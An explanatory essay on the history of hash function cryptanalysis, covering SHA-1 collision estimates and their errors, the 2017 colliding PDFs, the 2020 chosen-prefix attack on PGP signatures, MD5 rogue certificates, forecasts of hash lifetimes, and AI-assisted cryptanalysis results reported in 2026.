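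Six months later, in April 2006, NIST (2006) took the 2^63 attack more seriously. It accepted that Wang had found "a practical collision attack", although it knew of nobody who had yet used the method to find a collision. It called the attack practical because an attacker with large resources could carry out 2^63 computations. By the stricter meaning, which requires a verified collision, SHA-1's break was still theoretical. NIST's meaning is more useful for an agency worried about foreign governments, since a government that found a collision might not publish it. But it relies on an estimate being correct, and several later estimates were wrong.

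### Collisions for part of the function

Researchers meanwhile found real collisions for versions of SHA-1 with fewer steps. In *A Collision for 70-step SHA-1 in a Minute*, a set of conference slides, De Cannière, Mendel and Rechberger (2007) listed Wang's 58-step collision and a 64-step one from 2006. They put a question mark beside the full 80 steps. Their own 70-step collision took about 2^44 computations. Other researchers reached 73 steps in 2010, with about 2^50.7 computations, and 75 steps in 2011, with about 2^57.7.

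These results were the most reliable evidence available, since anyone could check a colliding pair in a moment. They could also be used to test Wang's estimates. In 2005 her team had estimated that finding a 70-step collision would take fewer than 2^50 operations, and the one found two years later took 1/64 of that limit.

It was much harder to tell from these results how close the full function was to a practical break. The exponent rose by about 2.2 per step between 70 and 73 steps, and by about 3.5 per step between 73 and 75. At 3.5 per step, the work needed for a collision on all 80 steps would have been about 2^75. Yet Stevens's 2013 estimate for the full function was 2^61, only about ten times the work of the 75-step collision. The teams had used different methods, so their results could not be expected to follow a straight line. Polk and colleagues had warned in 2011 that attacks on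 reduced versions measure a function's strength against a particular attack, "not how close it is to being broken".

A public attempt at all 80 steps failed. In 2007 researchers in Graz, Austria, asked volunteers for computing time to search for a full collision. One of them explained in a mailing-list discussion, *Potential SHA 1 Hack Using Distributed Computing*, that the team had found a faster way to generate and test candidate messages, but that the work required was "still quite high". The estimate was a little over 2^60. The project stopped in May 2009 "due to lack of progress", according to its web page, which Finney (2009) quoted in *SHA-1 in 2**52*. It isn't clear whether SHA-1 was harder to attack than the team had estimated or too few people had joined.

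### Claims that did not hold up

By 2013 researchers had made at least seven estimates of the computation needed to find a collision in full SHA-1. Stevens reviewed most of them in *New collision attacks on SHA-1 based on optimal joint local-collision analysis*, which also presented his own attack.

| Year | Claimed cost | Researchers | Standing in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2^69 | Wang, Yin and Yu | Published |
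| 2005 | 2^63 | Wang, Yao and Yao | Unpublished, partly verified |
| 2007 | Between 2^60 and 2^61 | Mendel, Rechberger and Rijmen | Unpublished conference talk |
| 2008 | 2^51 | Manuel | Missing from the published version |
| 2009 | 2^52 | McDonald, Hawkes and Pieprzyk | Withdrawn by its authors |
| 2011 | 2^58 | Chen | Doctoral thesis, doubted by Stevens |
| 2013 | 2^61 | Stevens | Published, with code for the main part |

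The 2^52 claim caused the most excitement. McDonald, Hawkes and Pieprzyk announced it in *SHA-1 collisions now 2^52*, a short conference talk in spring 2009. If they were right, the billion-hash machine would have needed 52 days to find a collision, compared with 292 years using the 2^63 attack. When the news reached the cryptography mailing list on April 30, Metzger (2009) responded in *SHA-1 collisions now at 2^{52}?* that the need to move away from SHA-1 was "no longer theoretical". Greg Rose of the chip company Qualcomm replied under the same title that "the writing has been on the wall" since Wang's attacks years earlier (Rose, 2009).

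McDonald, Hawkes and Pieprzyk (2009) posted the full paper *Differential Path for SHA-1 with complexity* in June and withdrew it in August. In the note that replaced it, they explained that they had relied on a complexity calculation Stéphane Manuel published in November 2008, and had since discovered that it was wrong. Manuel had claimed an attack with a complexity of 2^51 in an online version of his paper, but the claim does not appear in the conference version.

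It would have been hard to tell which estimate was wrong from how researchers presented them. The 2^52 attack had a written paper and the 2^63 attack had only talks and slides, yet 2^63 was much closer to the work a collision eventually took. The absence of a collision was better evidence. Many groups could have run a 2^52 attack, so after allowing some time to write the software, each month without a collision should have made people more doubtful of that estimate. The lack of a collision showed very little about the 2^63 estimate, because hardly anyone could afford to run an attack that large.

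Users could also respond sensibly without knowing which estimate was right. Rose's reason for leaving SHA-1 was the 2005 attack, so it didn't depend on the 2^52 claim. Someone who had waited for that claim before acting might have concluded in August 2009 that the danger had passed, even though the original attack was still valid.

### Stevens's estimate

Many of the difficulties in estimating how much computation an attack needed came from interactions between local collisions. Researchers usually calculated each one's chance of success separately, then combined the results with approximate corrections. Stevens developed a method for calculating the highest possible chance of success for a whole set of local collisions together. He also used it to check other people's claims and found that Rafi Chen had used too high a probability for the last few steps, so Chen's estimate of 2^58 might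 be about eleven times too low.

Stevens estimated the complexity of his own collision attack at 2^61. It was an identical-prefix attack, meaning the two colliding messages begin with the same content. He implemented the main component, a near-collision attack with a complexity of 2^57.5, and published the code so that others could check it. No earlier claim about the full function had come with a public implementation. He based the 2^57.5 figure partly on the program's measured speed, and confirmed the chances of success by running parts of the attack.

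The best credible estimate had therefore fallen from 2^69 to 2^61 in eight years, a factor of 256, of which Wang's improvement in the first six months accounted for a factor of 64. The work needed to attack SHA-0 had fallen much faster, by a factor of about 33 million between 1998 and 2006. The NSA saying that Schneier quoted was correct about the direction of progress but gave no indication of its speed.

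Stevens's estimate was still too low. When he and other researchers carried out an attack based on his 2013 work in 2017, it took the equivalent of 2^63.1 computations, more than four times his estimate. Stevens and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the inefficiency of graphics processors and of spreading the work over several data centres. The rest came largely from the second block, which Stevens had not implemented in 2013. He had expected it to be about as easy as the first, but it proved much more complicated to build than the published research had suggested.

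## SHA-1 from 2015 to 2020: broken in practice

When Stevens published his attack in 2013, a large company or a government could have afforded to run it, but nobody had published a SHA-1 collision. In 2015 researchers found a collision in SHA-1's compression function alone. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and in 2020 researchers showed how to move a signature from one person's key to a key in someone else's name.

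### A collision in the compression function

The free-start collision that Stevens and colleagues published in October 2015 took about 10 days on 64 graphics cards, the equivalent of 2^57.5 hash computations. Renting the same computing power from Amazon would have cost about $2,000.

SHA-1's steps can be reversed, so the team could start in the middle of the calculation and work back to whatever starting state led there. That state would almost never be the one the standard requires, so the team did not produce two files with the same SHA-1 hash.

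The team called it "the first practical break of the full SHA-1", which is true only of the compression function. Anyone could confirm the collision by running the team's short test program. The hash function people used was still broken only in theory.

The work also showed that graphics cards are well suited to this kind of attack. A free-start collision for 76 of the 80 steps took just over four days on a single card, compared with an estimated 150 days on a four-core processor. The team used the measured speeds to estimate that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, well below earlier forecasts.

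### Two PDF files with one hash

On February 23, 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, released two PDF files that look different but have the same SHA-1 hash. In their press release, CWI and Google (2017) announced that they had broken SHA-1 "in practice". The project had taken two years.

This was an identical-prefix collision. The two files begin with the same content, differ in two consecutive 64-byte blocks, and can then be identical to the end. These blocks are too small to hold a second contract, so the team designed the shared opening to make them affect how a PDF viewer reads the image data that follows. The viewer then shows a different picture for each file.

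The computationally intensive search was needed only once, because the published blocks work for any number of PDF pairs. After those blocks, SHA-1's internal state is the same for both files, and it stays the same if identical content is added to each. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) gave the example of two insurance contracts with drastically different terms. They planned to wait 90 days before releasing code that would let anyone turn two images into a colliding pair of PDFs.

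### Why it took more than 2^61

The attack took 2^63.1 hash computations to find two colliding blocks, more than the 2^61 that Stevens had estimated. Google ran the search for the first block on ordinary processors at eight locations. This took about 3,600 processor-years, and the team then used another 3,000 to find an alternative solution for more freedom in the next stage. The second block took about 100 years of graphics-card time and accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total work.

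The second block was harder because it left Stevens and colleagues fewer choices. The first block could leave any of a set of differences in the state, and the team could adjust the content before it. The second block had to start from the exact states that the first had produced and cancel the exact difference between them, so the team couldn't plan this stage in detail until it had finished the first. At one point the early steps had too many conditions for any message to satisfy, and the team needed a new technique to save the project.

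Part of the gap arises because cryptographers measure an attack by dividing its running time by the time the same hardware takes to compute one hash. Graphics cards are very fast at plain hashing but lose some of that advantage on a complicated attack, so the same attack counts as more hash computations when it runs on a card. The 76-step attack counted as 2^49.1 computations on a processor and 2^50.25 on the best card, more than twice as many, even though the card ran it about 35 times faster.

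The total would have been higher without some luck. The team found the second block after about 370,000 promising candidates, having expected to need two and a half times as many. Stevens and colleagues thought the same attack could have taken anywhere from 2^62.3 to 2^65.1 computations, a sevenfold range, so the decimal in 2^63.1 deserves little weight.

Even with these difficulties, the attack was over 100,000 times faster than brute force. The flaws in SHA-1's design had reduced the theoretical work from 2^80 to 2^61, a factor of about 500,000, and the practical problems then multiplied the work by four. A single card of one model that Google used would have needed about 95 years for the second block, while a brute-force search on the same card would have taken some 14 million years. Brute force is slower because it relies on two unrelated hash values matching by chance, whereas the attack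 tries only pairs of messages whose differences have a good chance of cancelling.

Google used its own machines, so the team could only estimate what an outsider would have paid. Renting graphics cards from Amazon for the second block would have cost about $560,000 at the normal price, or $110,000 if the renter waited for cheaper spare capacity. The computation was larger than the public code-breaking records of the time. A 2016 calculation against another kind of cryptography had taken about a fifth as much work, though it probably used twice as much energy because it ran on ordinary processors. By then, a decent smartphone could find collisions for either MD5 or SHA-0.

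### A proof that anyone can check

The two PDFs turned SHA-1's theoretical break into a practical one, because anyone can verify the collision in about a second. Finding it took about nine quintillion hash computations, but checking it only requires running any SHA-1 program on both files, which gives the same 40 characters for each. Opening the files, or hashing them with SHA-256, confirms that they differ.

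Mathematicians call this kind of evidence a witness, meaning an object that may be very hard to find but proves a claim to anyone who checks it. People could accept the 2017 result without trusting Google or understanding local collisions. Earlier claims about the full SHA-1 had no witness, so the mistaken 2^52 estimate of 2009 could stand for months.

The PDFs don't prove the paper's figures of 2^63.1 computations and 6,500 processor-years, since someone who knew a much faster attack could have produced the same two files. Those figures depend on the team's own records. The files also aren't evidence for or against preimage resistance. Although one pair of files can prove that a hash function is not collision resistant, no file could have proved in 2004 that SHA-1 was.

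The next day, NIST's *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017) congratulated the team on "the challenging jump from theory to a practical demonstration".

### Why a chosen prefix matters more

An identical-prefix collision is hard to exploit because everything before the colliding blocks must be the same in both files. This was not a problem with PDFs, but a website certificate names its owner near the beginning, before the public key. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Xiaoyun Wang made two certificates with the same MD5 hash by hiding the colliding blocks in the public keys, which look random anyway. Both certificates had to name the same owner. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues pointed out in *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008) that this severely limited what a criminal could do with them.

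A chosen-prefix collision removes this restriction, because the two beginnings can differ. Stevens and two colleagues showed how to do this for MD5 in 2007, and produced certificates for two different owners. Some certificate authorities kept using MD5. According to *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, by Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, some issuers thought the remaining obstacles were too high, while others were unaware of the danger. The attacker would have to know in advance the serial number and dates the issuer would put in the certificate, and the method produced public keys longer than many issuers accepted.

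In 2008 the team found an issuer whose automated system made both the serial number and the dates predictable. The researchers had collected about 30,000 certificates from trusted issuers on the web. About 9,000 of these still had MD5 signatures, and this issuer had issued nearly all of them. The team improved the attack so that the keys were short enough, then ran it on a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. In a short account for a research magazine, Stevens wrote that each collision took one day, whereas the older method would have taken two months on the same consoles.

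The attempts failed on the first three weekends, sometimes because the certificate arrived a second late and sometimes because another customer's order had taken the serial number. An attempt succeeded on the fourth weekend, by which time the researchers had spent $657 on certificates.

They had bought an ordinary website certificate, but its signature was also valid for a second certificate that the issuer had never seen. The second certificate made them a certificate authority, so they could issue a certificate for any website and every common browser would accept it. A bank could not protect itself by using a certificate with a stronger hash function, because a forger could present a different certificate in the bank's name.

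To prevent abuse, Sotirov and colleagues dated their certificate August 2004, so browsers would reject it as expired, and kept its private key secret. They published both certificates so that "everyone can verify our claims", but withheld the details of the method for over two months. The affected issuers, who had ignored four years of papers about MD5, stopped using it within hours.

### Two keys and one signature

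The same kind of attack on SHA-1, a chosen-prefix collision, took eleven more years. Stevens's 2013 version needed about 2^77.1 operations, and a 2019 version, which nobody had run, needed between 2^66.9 and 2^69.4. Leurent and Peyrin reduced the expected work to about 2^63.4 and completed the computation in the summer of 2019. They reported the result, the first actual chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* in January 2020.

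Two different beginnings leave the function in two unrelated states, so the attack first has to bring them closer together. Leurent and Peyrin did this with a birthday search, which looked for a pair of states whose difference they knew how to remove. They then added nine blocks, each of which cancelled part of the difference, until none was left. The search took 34 days, longer than expected, because they needed more than twice the predicted number of partial matches. They were luckier with the blocks and found all nine in September 2019. The whole attack took the equivalent of 2^63.6 computations, within about 10 per cent of their estimate for the cards they used.

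"SHA-1 is a Shambles" demonstrated a SHA-1 collision on PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email and files. PGP users can confirm each other's identities without a central authority. If Carol has checked that a key belongs to Alice, she signs a statement saying so, and people who trust Carol can trust the key. PGP users call this network of signatures the Web of Trust.

Suppose Bob wants to impersonate Alice. He creates two keys, the first with his own name and photograph and the second with Alice's name, so that the statement about his photograph and the statement about Alice's name have the same SHA-1 hash. He asks Carol to sign the first key and its photograph, which she does after checking that he is Bob. He then copies her signature to the second key, where it is also valid. Bob controls that key too, so he can sign documents as Alice, with Carol apparently vouching for him.

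The attack needed a chosen-prefix collision rather than an identical-prefix one because the two keys have different lengths, and the data to be signed begins with a header that depends on the length. The names come after the colliding blocks, so Leurent and Peyrin could compute the collision before choosing any names, and Bob could reuse it against as many people as he liked. With the MD5 certificates, the name came first, so each new name needed a new collision. Leurent and Peyrin gave their example keys a creation date far in the future to prevent misuse.

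Brinkmann (2020), in *"SHA-1 is a Shambles" and forging PGP WoT signatures*, told the people who maintain the PGP standard that the attack was "not stealthy", because anyone inspecting the keys could find Alice's name hidden in Bob's photograph, or the photograph hidden in the key with Alice's name. He recommended that people stop signing photographs. He also noticed that the same money could have paid for two keys with identical fingerprints, the SHA-1 hashes that PGP software uses to identify keys. Brinkmann knew of no attack based on such a pair, but thought it might trigger bugs in software that assumes fingerprints are unique.

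### What the attack cost

Leurent and Peyrin expected to pay a large cloud provider about $160,000. Instead, they paid another company $75,600 to rent 150 ordinary PCs for two months, each with six graphics cards meant for games or cryptocurrency mining. About a quarter of the card time was wasted, partly because the cards sat idle while the researchers prepared each new block by hand.

By the time "SHA-1 is a Shambles" was published, rental prices for graphics cards had fallen. The paper estimated that repeating its attack would cost $45,000, and that an identical-prefix collision like the one of 2017 would cost $11,000. Nobody had paid either sum, but both estimates were based on measured speeds and an advertised price of about $35 a month per card. Better methods had also reduced the expected work for an identical-prefix collision by a factor of about 11.

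Leurent and Peyrin estimated that someone with their methods could have found a chosen-prefix collision in 2010 for a few million dollars, using a cluster of PlayStation 3s like the one the US military owned. SHA-1 was still the most widely used hash function at the time. Collisions may therefore have been possible years before the public attacks demonstrated them.

### GnuPG's response

GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, had two supported branches in 2019. The older one still signed other people's keys with SHA-1 by default. The newer one did not, but it accepted SHA-1 key signatures from others, so the attack could also be used against its users.

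Leurent and Peyrin first discussed the problem with GnuPG's developers in May 2019 and told them about the actual collision on October 1. Eight weeks later, Koch (2019) announced in *GnuPG 2.2.18 released* that the newer branch would ignore SHA-1 signatures on keys if the signatures were made after January 19, 2019, unless users overrode the rule. The cut-off let people keep their older signatures, and an attacker couldn't easily get around it by backdating a signature, because the signer signs the date too.

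The same announcement gave SHA-1 hashes for checking the downloaded software. This was defensible because an outsider who wants to replace the official file needs a second preimage, which none of these attacks provides.

The fix reached users slowly. Deslauriers (2020), in *GnuPG vulnerability*, announced it for Ubuntu 18.04, a version of Linux, in September 2020, about ten months after GnuPG had released it. Debian's *CVE-2019-14855*, an entry in its security tracker, still lists the old branch as vulnerable. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-14855* describes the flaw as directly affecting only versions that sign with SHA-1 by default. That is too narrow, because a person whose program accepts SHA-1 signatures can be deceived by one that someone else made with older software.

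However, probably few people were at risk. Only about 1 per cent of the identity signatures that PGP users made in 2019 relied on SHA-1, and the Web of Trust had already fallen out of favour. By then, people mainly used GnuPG to check Linux software packages, which usually involves trusting particular keys directly.

### "Virtually no security in practice"

Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures "now offer virtually no security in practice". Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, thought this went too far. In *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks* (2020), he wrote that the claim held only if the attacker had two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery, and could put arbitrary data into the signed message. He said he wanted to help people with older products work out where the main risks were, not to play down the result.

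The cost was already the weakest part of his objection. A criminal who expects to steal more than $45,000 can still profit after paying for the attack, and against PGP, an attacker can pay once and target any number of victims.

A time limit is a better defence, but only in some systems. When a browser opens a secure connection, the two sides may sign a record of their opening messages. An attacker who wants to interfere has to produce a collision before the connection times out, usually within seconds, which Leurent and Peyrin agreed was far from practical. Bob, by contrast, can spend two months on his collision before he approaches Carol.

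The most durable of Gutmann's conditions is that the message must have room for the colliding blocks, because cheaper computers don't remove that requirement. Brinkmann noted that the short keys used in elliptic-curve cryptography don't have enough room. A certificate authority gets similar protection by putting an unpredictable serial number near the start of each certificate, so that an attacker can't know in advance what data to compute a collision for.

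Signatures on documents that no attacker helped to prepare were also still safe unless someone found a second preimage, as Kaliski had pointed out in 2005. "Virtually no security" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

It is still the better rule for software that accepts or rejects signatures. Gutmann's conditions are useful to an engineer who knows what a system signs and who supplies the data. A program that receives a signed file usually has neither piece of information. It can check that the signature matches the hash value, but not whether somebody spent two months preparing a second file with the same hash.

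## How well experts predicted when a cryptographic function would fail

In October 2012, more than four years before anyone published a SHA-1 collision, Jesse Walker of Intel estimated when an attacker could afford to find one. He posted his calculation to a mailing list about hash functions, and Schneier reprinted it in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (2012). The forecast was roughly right, although several of its numbers were badly wrong.

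### Walker's calculation

Walker first estimated that Stevens's attack would take 2^74 processor cycles, or ticks of the processor's internal clock. He multiplied an early figure for the attack, 2^60 hash computations, by the 2^14 cycles he assumed a processor needs to hash one block.

He then worked out how many cycles a server provides in a year. A single core ran at about 2^31 (two billion) cycles per second. A server had four processors with eight cores each, so it ran 2^36 cycles per second. A year has about 2^25 seconds, so one server would provide 2^61 cycles a year. Dividing 2^74 by 2^61 gives 2^13, so the attack would take 8,192 servers a year.

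Amazon rented out servers for about $0.04 an hour, or $350 a year, so a collision in 2012 would have cost about $2.77 million.

Walker projected the price forward using Moore's law. He assumed that a server's power would double every 18 months while the rent stayed the same, so the price would fall by a factor of four every three years. His estimates were about $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

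According to Stevens and colleagues, these figures were the basis for the browser industry's plan to stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates by January 2017, a year before Walker expected criminals to be able to pay for an attack.

### Errors that cancelled out

Google found the first SHA-1 collision on its own machines, so there is no bill to compare with Walker's forecast. The table uses later estimates of what an outsider would have paid. Walker gave no figures for 2017 and 2020, so the forecasts for those years come from applying the rate at which he expected the cost to fall.

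| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | About $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000, for the second block alone |
| 2020 | About $69,000 | $11,000, with an improved attack |

The only actual payment to compare with Walker's forecast is the $75,600 that Leurent and Peyrin spent in 2019 on a chosen-prefix collision, which is harder to find than the kind he considered. His method gives about $109,000 for the easier kind in that year. Academics could therefore afford a collision about two years before he expected.

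The forecast was this close because its errors mostly offset one another. About an hour after Schneier posted it, a reader, Ilya Albrekht, pointed out that good software needed only about 2^8 cycles to hash a block. By his figures, Walker had made the attack look about 56 times too expensive. Another reader, Kevin Bowling, noted that the server Amazon rented for $0.04 an hour was far smaller than the 32-core machine in the calculation, which made the attack look perhaps ten times too cheap. The 2017 attack also took 2^63.1 computations instead of 2^60, nearly nine times as many. Together, the last two errors made the attack look about 86 times too cheap, slightly more than offsetting the first.

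If the forecast had used Albrekht's number of cycles, correcting only its biggest mistake, it would have put the 2015 price at about $12,500, far below the estimate that researchers reached that year from measured speeds. If all three errors had been in the same direction, the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of nearly 5,000, which is a delay of 18 years at one doubling every 18 months.

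Walker had also left out graphics cards, and no other error offset this one. He acknowledged the omission, saying that graphics cards and custom chips probably made replacing SHA-1 more urgent than his figures suggested. The 2015 estimate included the cards because Stevens and colleagues had just measured their speed in the free-start attack. It was based on 49 to 78 days of computing on 512 cards, and came to between a sixth and a ninth of Walker's price for that year.

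An error of that size matters less when the price is falling exponentially. At Walker's rate of decline, a price six to nine times too high is only four to five years out of date. The 2015 estimate also had a weakness, since it still assumed that Stevens's attack would take 2^61 computations.

Some readers of Schneier's blog were much too pessimistic. One bet that SHA-1 would be broken within a year, as MD5 had been. Another calculated that $19,000 worth of the newest Bitcoin-mining chips could perform 2^60 hash computations in less than two weeks, but noted that those chips could only do Bitcoin's kind of hashing, so they couldn't be used to find SHA-1 collisions.

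The next day, Walker wrote that "there are many ways my model could be wrong" and invited people to fix it. But he objected to arguing about whether to replace SHA-1 without any model or data.

### SHA-256 outlived its forecast

A forecast about SHA-1's successor was much less accurate. At NIST's 2005 workshop, a panel discussed whether SHA-256 was a suitable replacement. Chang and Dworkin report that Orr Dunkelman of the Technion in Israel thought SHA-256 would likely be broken within five to ten years. He estimated that the techniques available then could probably break 40 of its 64 steps, or 45 with some modifications.

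Antoine Joux, whose team had found the first SHA-0 collision, doubted that even 40 steps would be easy. The stretching stage in SHA-256 is more complicated than the one in SHA-1, and he thought breaking it would take new techniques. The panel generally agreed that theoretical attacks might appear within the next decade but probably wouldn't be practical.

By December 2026, more than a decade after Dunkelman's deadline, nobody had published a collision attack on the full SHA-256. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) presents the best public attack, which covers 38 of the 64 steps and takes about 2^104.3 hash computations, compared with 2^128 for brute force. The attack is theoretical even against the shortened function, since a machine computing a billion hashes per second would need nearly 800 trillion years to complete it. The same method did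 not produce a useful attack on 39 steps.

Progress towards this point came in jumps. The 2013 record of 31 steps stood for more than a decade. In February 2026, *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) raised it to 37. In May, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues) reported the first practical collision attack on 35 steps, four more than the previous practical record. The June paper then reduced the complexity of a 36-step attack to about 2^58.1, which is low enough to carry out.

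The difficulty also increases quickly with each step. Between 36 and 38 steps the exponent rises by about 23 per step, whereas for SHA-1 it rose by two to four per step in the versions researchers attacked between 2007 and 2011. If the exponent rose by another 23, an attack on 39 steps would take roughly as much computation as brute force. A new idea could change the rate, as one did in February, so this doesn't guarantee that the other 26 steps are safe.

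Attacks on preimage resistance cover more steps, but the standard is much easier to meet because they only have to beat brute force, which takes about 2^256 computations. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, extended the record from 45 steps to 47. They call this the first improvement in theoretical attacks on SHA-256 and its relatives in a decade. Researchers have found actual preimages only for much shorter versions. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* reached 20 steps in November 2026.

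Attacks have passed Dunkelman's 45 steps if a theoretical preimage attack counts as a break. But the workshop was held because of collisions, and after 21 years no collision attack has reached even his 40 steps.

He may have been wrong because he made his forecast soon after the breaks of MD5, SHA-0 and SHA-1, when it was natural to expect more breaks. William Burr of NIST had made the opposite mistake a few months earlier, when he saw little reason to expect a successful attack on the full SHA-1. Joux did better than either by identifying what an attack would need and declining to say when somebody would find it.

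### Rules of thumb for a hash function's lifetime

Others set aside the details of particular attacks and asked how long hash functions usually last. *Hash Function Lifecycles and Future Resiliency* (Johnson, 2005) divides a function's life into four phases. Designing the function takes years, as does the next phase, in which researchers look for theoretical attacks. Software then uses the function for perhaps decades, during which actual attacks appear. Finally, people stop using it for new data but may keep checking old signatures with it for decades more.

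This gives the order of events but little information about their dates. Even the order didn't hold for SHA-1, whose first theoretical break came ten years after its publication, when it was already in use worldwide. Johnson, who worked at the security company Entrust CygnaCom, didn't claim much precision. He hoped a hash function might survive for decades but thought people should plan for one that didn't. He recommended a design competition every five or ten years and a backup function, preferably built on different principles, that software could switch to immediately.

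In March 2014 Jerry Leichter wrote on a cryptography mailing list that it would be prudent to assume a maximum practical lifetime of around 15 years for a hash function. He based this on 12 years for MD5, from 1992 to 2004, and 10 years for SHA-1, from 1995 to 2005. For SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, he counted 13 years from its publication in 2001 until it came "under suspicion by 2012 or so", though those dates are only 11 years apart. He then subtracted three years for public examination before anyone relies on a new function, which left 12 years of use.

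ianG (2014), in *BLAKE2*, replied that Leichter had forgotten SHA-0, which "lasted about a month" and would bring down the average. It was really eleven months from publication to NIST's announcement of the flaw, but the omission was real. He also pointed out that 12 years is short for certificate authorities, which want their most important keys to last for up to 30.

A bigger problem with Leichter's estimate is that his three lifetimes end with different kinds of event. MD5's ends with an actual collision, SHA-1's with a theoretical break and SHA-2's with a suspicion. If a lifetime ends only when somebody publishes a collision, MD5 lasted 12 years, SHA-0 lasted 11 and SHA-1 lasted 22. The average happens to be 15, the same as Leichter's figure. But SHA-256 is now 25 years old and has no known collision, so anyone following his rule would have replaced it about ten years ago, which has so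 far proved unnecessary.

An average like this leaves out the functions that haven't been broken. SHA-256 has lasted at least 25 years, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. Including it at that age raises the average from 15 years to 17.5, and the average will keep rising every year until somebody finds a collision. Statisticians have methods for lifetimes that haven't ended yet, but no method can produce a reliable estimate from four examples.

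Valerie Aurora's chart, *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes*, avoids this mistake. It shows eleven functions or families year by year from 1990 to 2017, with a colour for each stage from peer review to the first collision. It includes RIPEMD-160, SHA-2 and SHA-3, although nobody has published a collision for the full version of any of them. Aurora doesn't reduce the chart to a single number. She advises having a plan to move to a new hash every few years if a system uses hashes to label data that malicious people can supply.

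Even eleven rows overstate how much evidence there is, because the failures were not independent. The chart gives MD5, RIPEMD and HAVAL-128 the same footnote for 2004, which refers to Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues. The three functions failed together because this team had found a better way to attack functions of their type. The failures of SHA-0 and SHA-1 were also linked.

Johnson warned in 2005 that an attack on either SHA-256 or SHA-512 might work on the other, because the same organisation had designed both. They were the only two NIST functions that cryptographers still fully trusted. The 2026 attacks support his warning, since the May paper used one approach to reach 35 steps of both functions. But belonging to the same family doesn't reliably predict failure either, since SHA-256 is in the same broad family as MD5 and SHA-1 and has outlasted both.

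### Cheaper computing and new ideas

An attack gets cheaper when computing gets cheaper or when someone finds a way to do it with fewer computations. Walker extrapolated only the price of computing. He assumed the attack would always take 2^60 computations, and added that any improvement in cryptanalysis would make it even cheaper.

That was a sensible division. Computing gets cheaper because many companies make many small improvements, and by 2012 decades of figures showed the trend. Forecasters could still get details wrong, as Walker did with graphics cards, but they could use each year's new prices to correct themselves.

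Progress from new ideas follows no such trend. Wang and her colleagues reduced the estimated work for a SHA-1 collision by a factor of 64 in six months, and the next eight years brought only another factor of four. For SHA-256, the number of steps that collision attacks could reach stayed the same for more than a decade, then rose by seven in the first half of 2026. Extrapolating from the flat period in 2025 would have predicted no change, and extrapolating from the first half of 2026 would predict attacks on all 64 steps within about two years, but neither extrapolation has a sound basis. A commenter on Walker's forecast, under the name meir, made the same point, writing that a thousandfold improvement "could pop up tomorrow morning".

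New ideas for attacks are the only serious danger to a function with a large enough hash value. A brute-force search for a SHA-256 collision takes 2^128 computations, which is 2^65 times the work that Google and its partners did in 2017. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, it would take almost a century for brute force to become as feasible as that attack was. Growth in computing power can be forecast well, but it hardly matters for SHA-256.

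### What AI found in 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find new attacks. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presented two that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found, each using about $100,000 of computing.

One attack was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by powerful quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. The AI model found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, guided by a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

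The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, but they are weaker than their designers intended. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls HAWK-256 a "toy version" and focuses on HAWK-512, which was supposed to offer 128 bits of security. The attack reduces that to at most 108 bits, and speculatively to as few as 81. Restoring the intended strength would require doubling the key size, and small size was one of HAWK's main attractions.

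HAWK's own submission team then withdrew it from NIST's process, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, a page last updated on October 13. NIST did not reject HAWK, and had chosen it for the third round only that May. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides from August, says that HAWK was a candidate until July 29. SC Media reported that same day that it was still a candidate, which was probably accurate for a few hours at most.

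The other July result concerned AES, the US government's standard cipher since 2001 and one of the most closely studied algorithms in cryptography. The common version has ten rounds, and the model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody could carry out the attack, because it would require having 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. The model had ended its early attempts by predicting that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher, but it found the improvement within days of being set to work on seven rounds.

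The attack on HAWK-256 was much easier to confirm than the attack on AES. Anyone can run the HAWK-256 attack and see whether it recovers the key, just as anyone can check the two colliding PDFs of 2017. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, also describes the two results as "very different in quality".

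Aumasson, a cryptographer, admired the work but saw no threat to AES. He thought the more significant result might be that the model had found no stronger attack. Like 25 years of failed attempts by people, this is evidence that AES is secure. It is hard to say how much this adds, because only one model was used, the search was fairly short, and a later model may do better.

There is more reason to worry about less thoroughly studied ciphers. Anthropic also reported an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed about 2^86 operations, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company had not finished analysing that result. It had also improved attacks on SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten.

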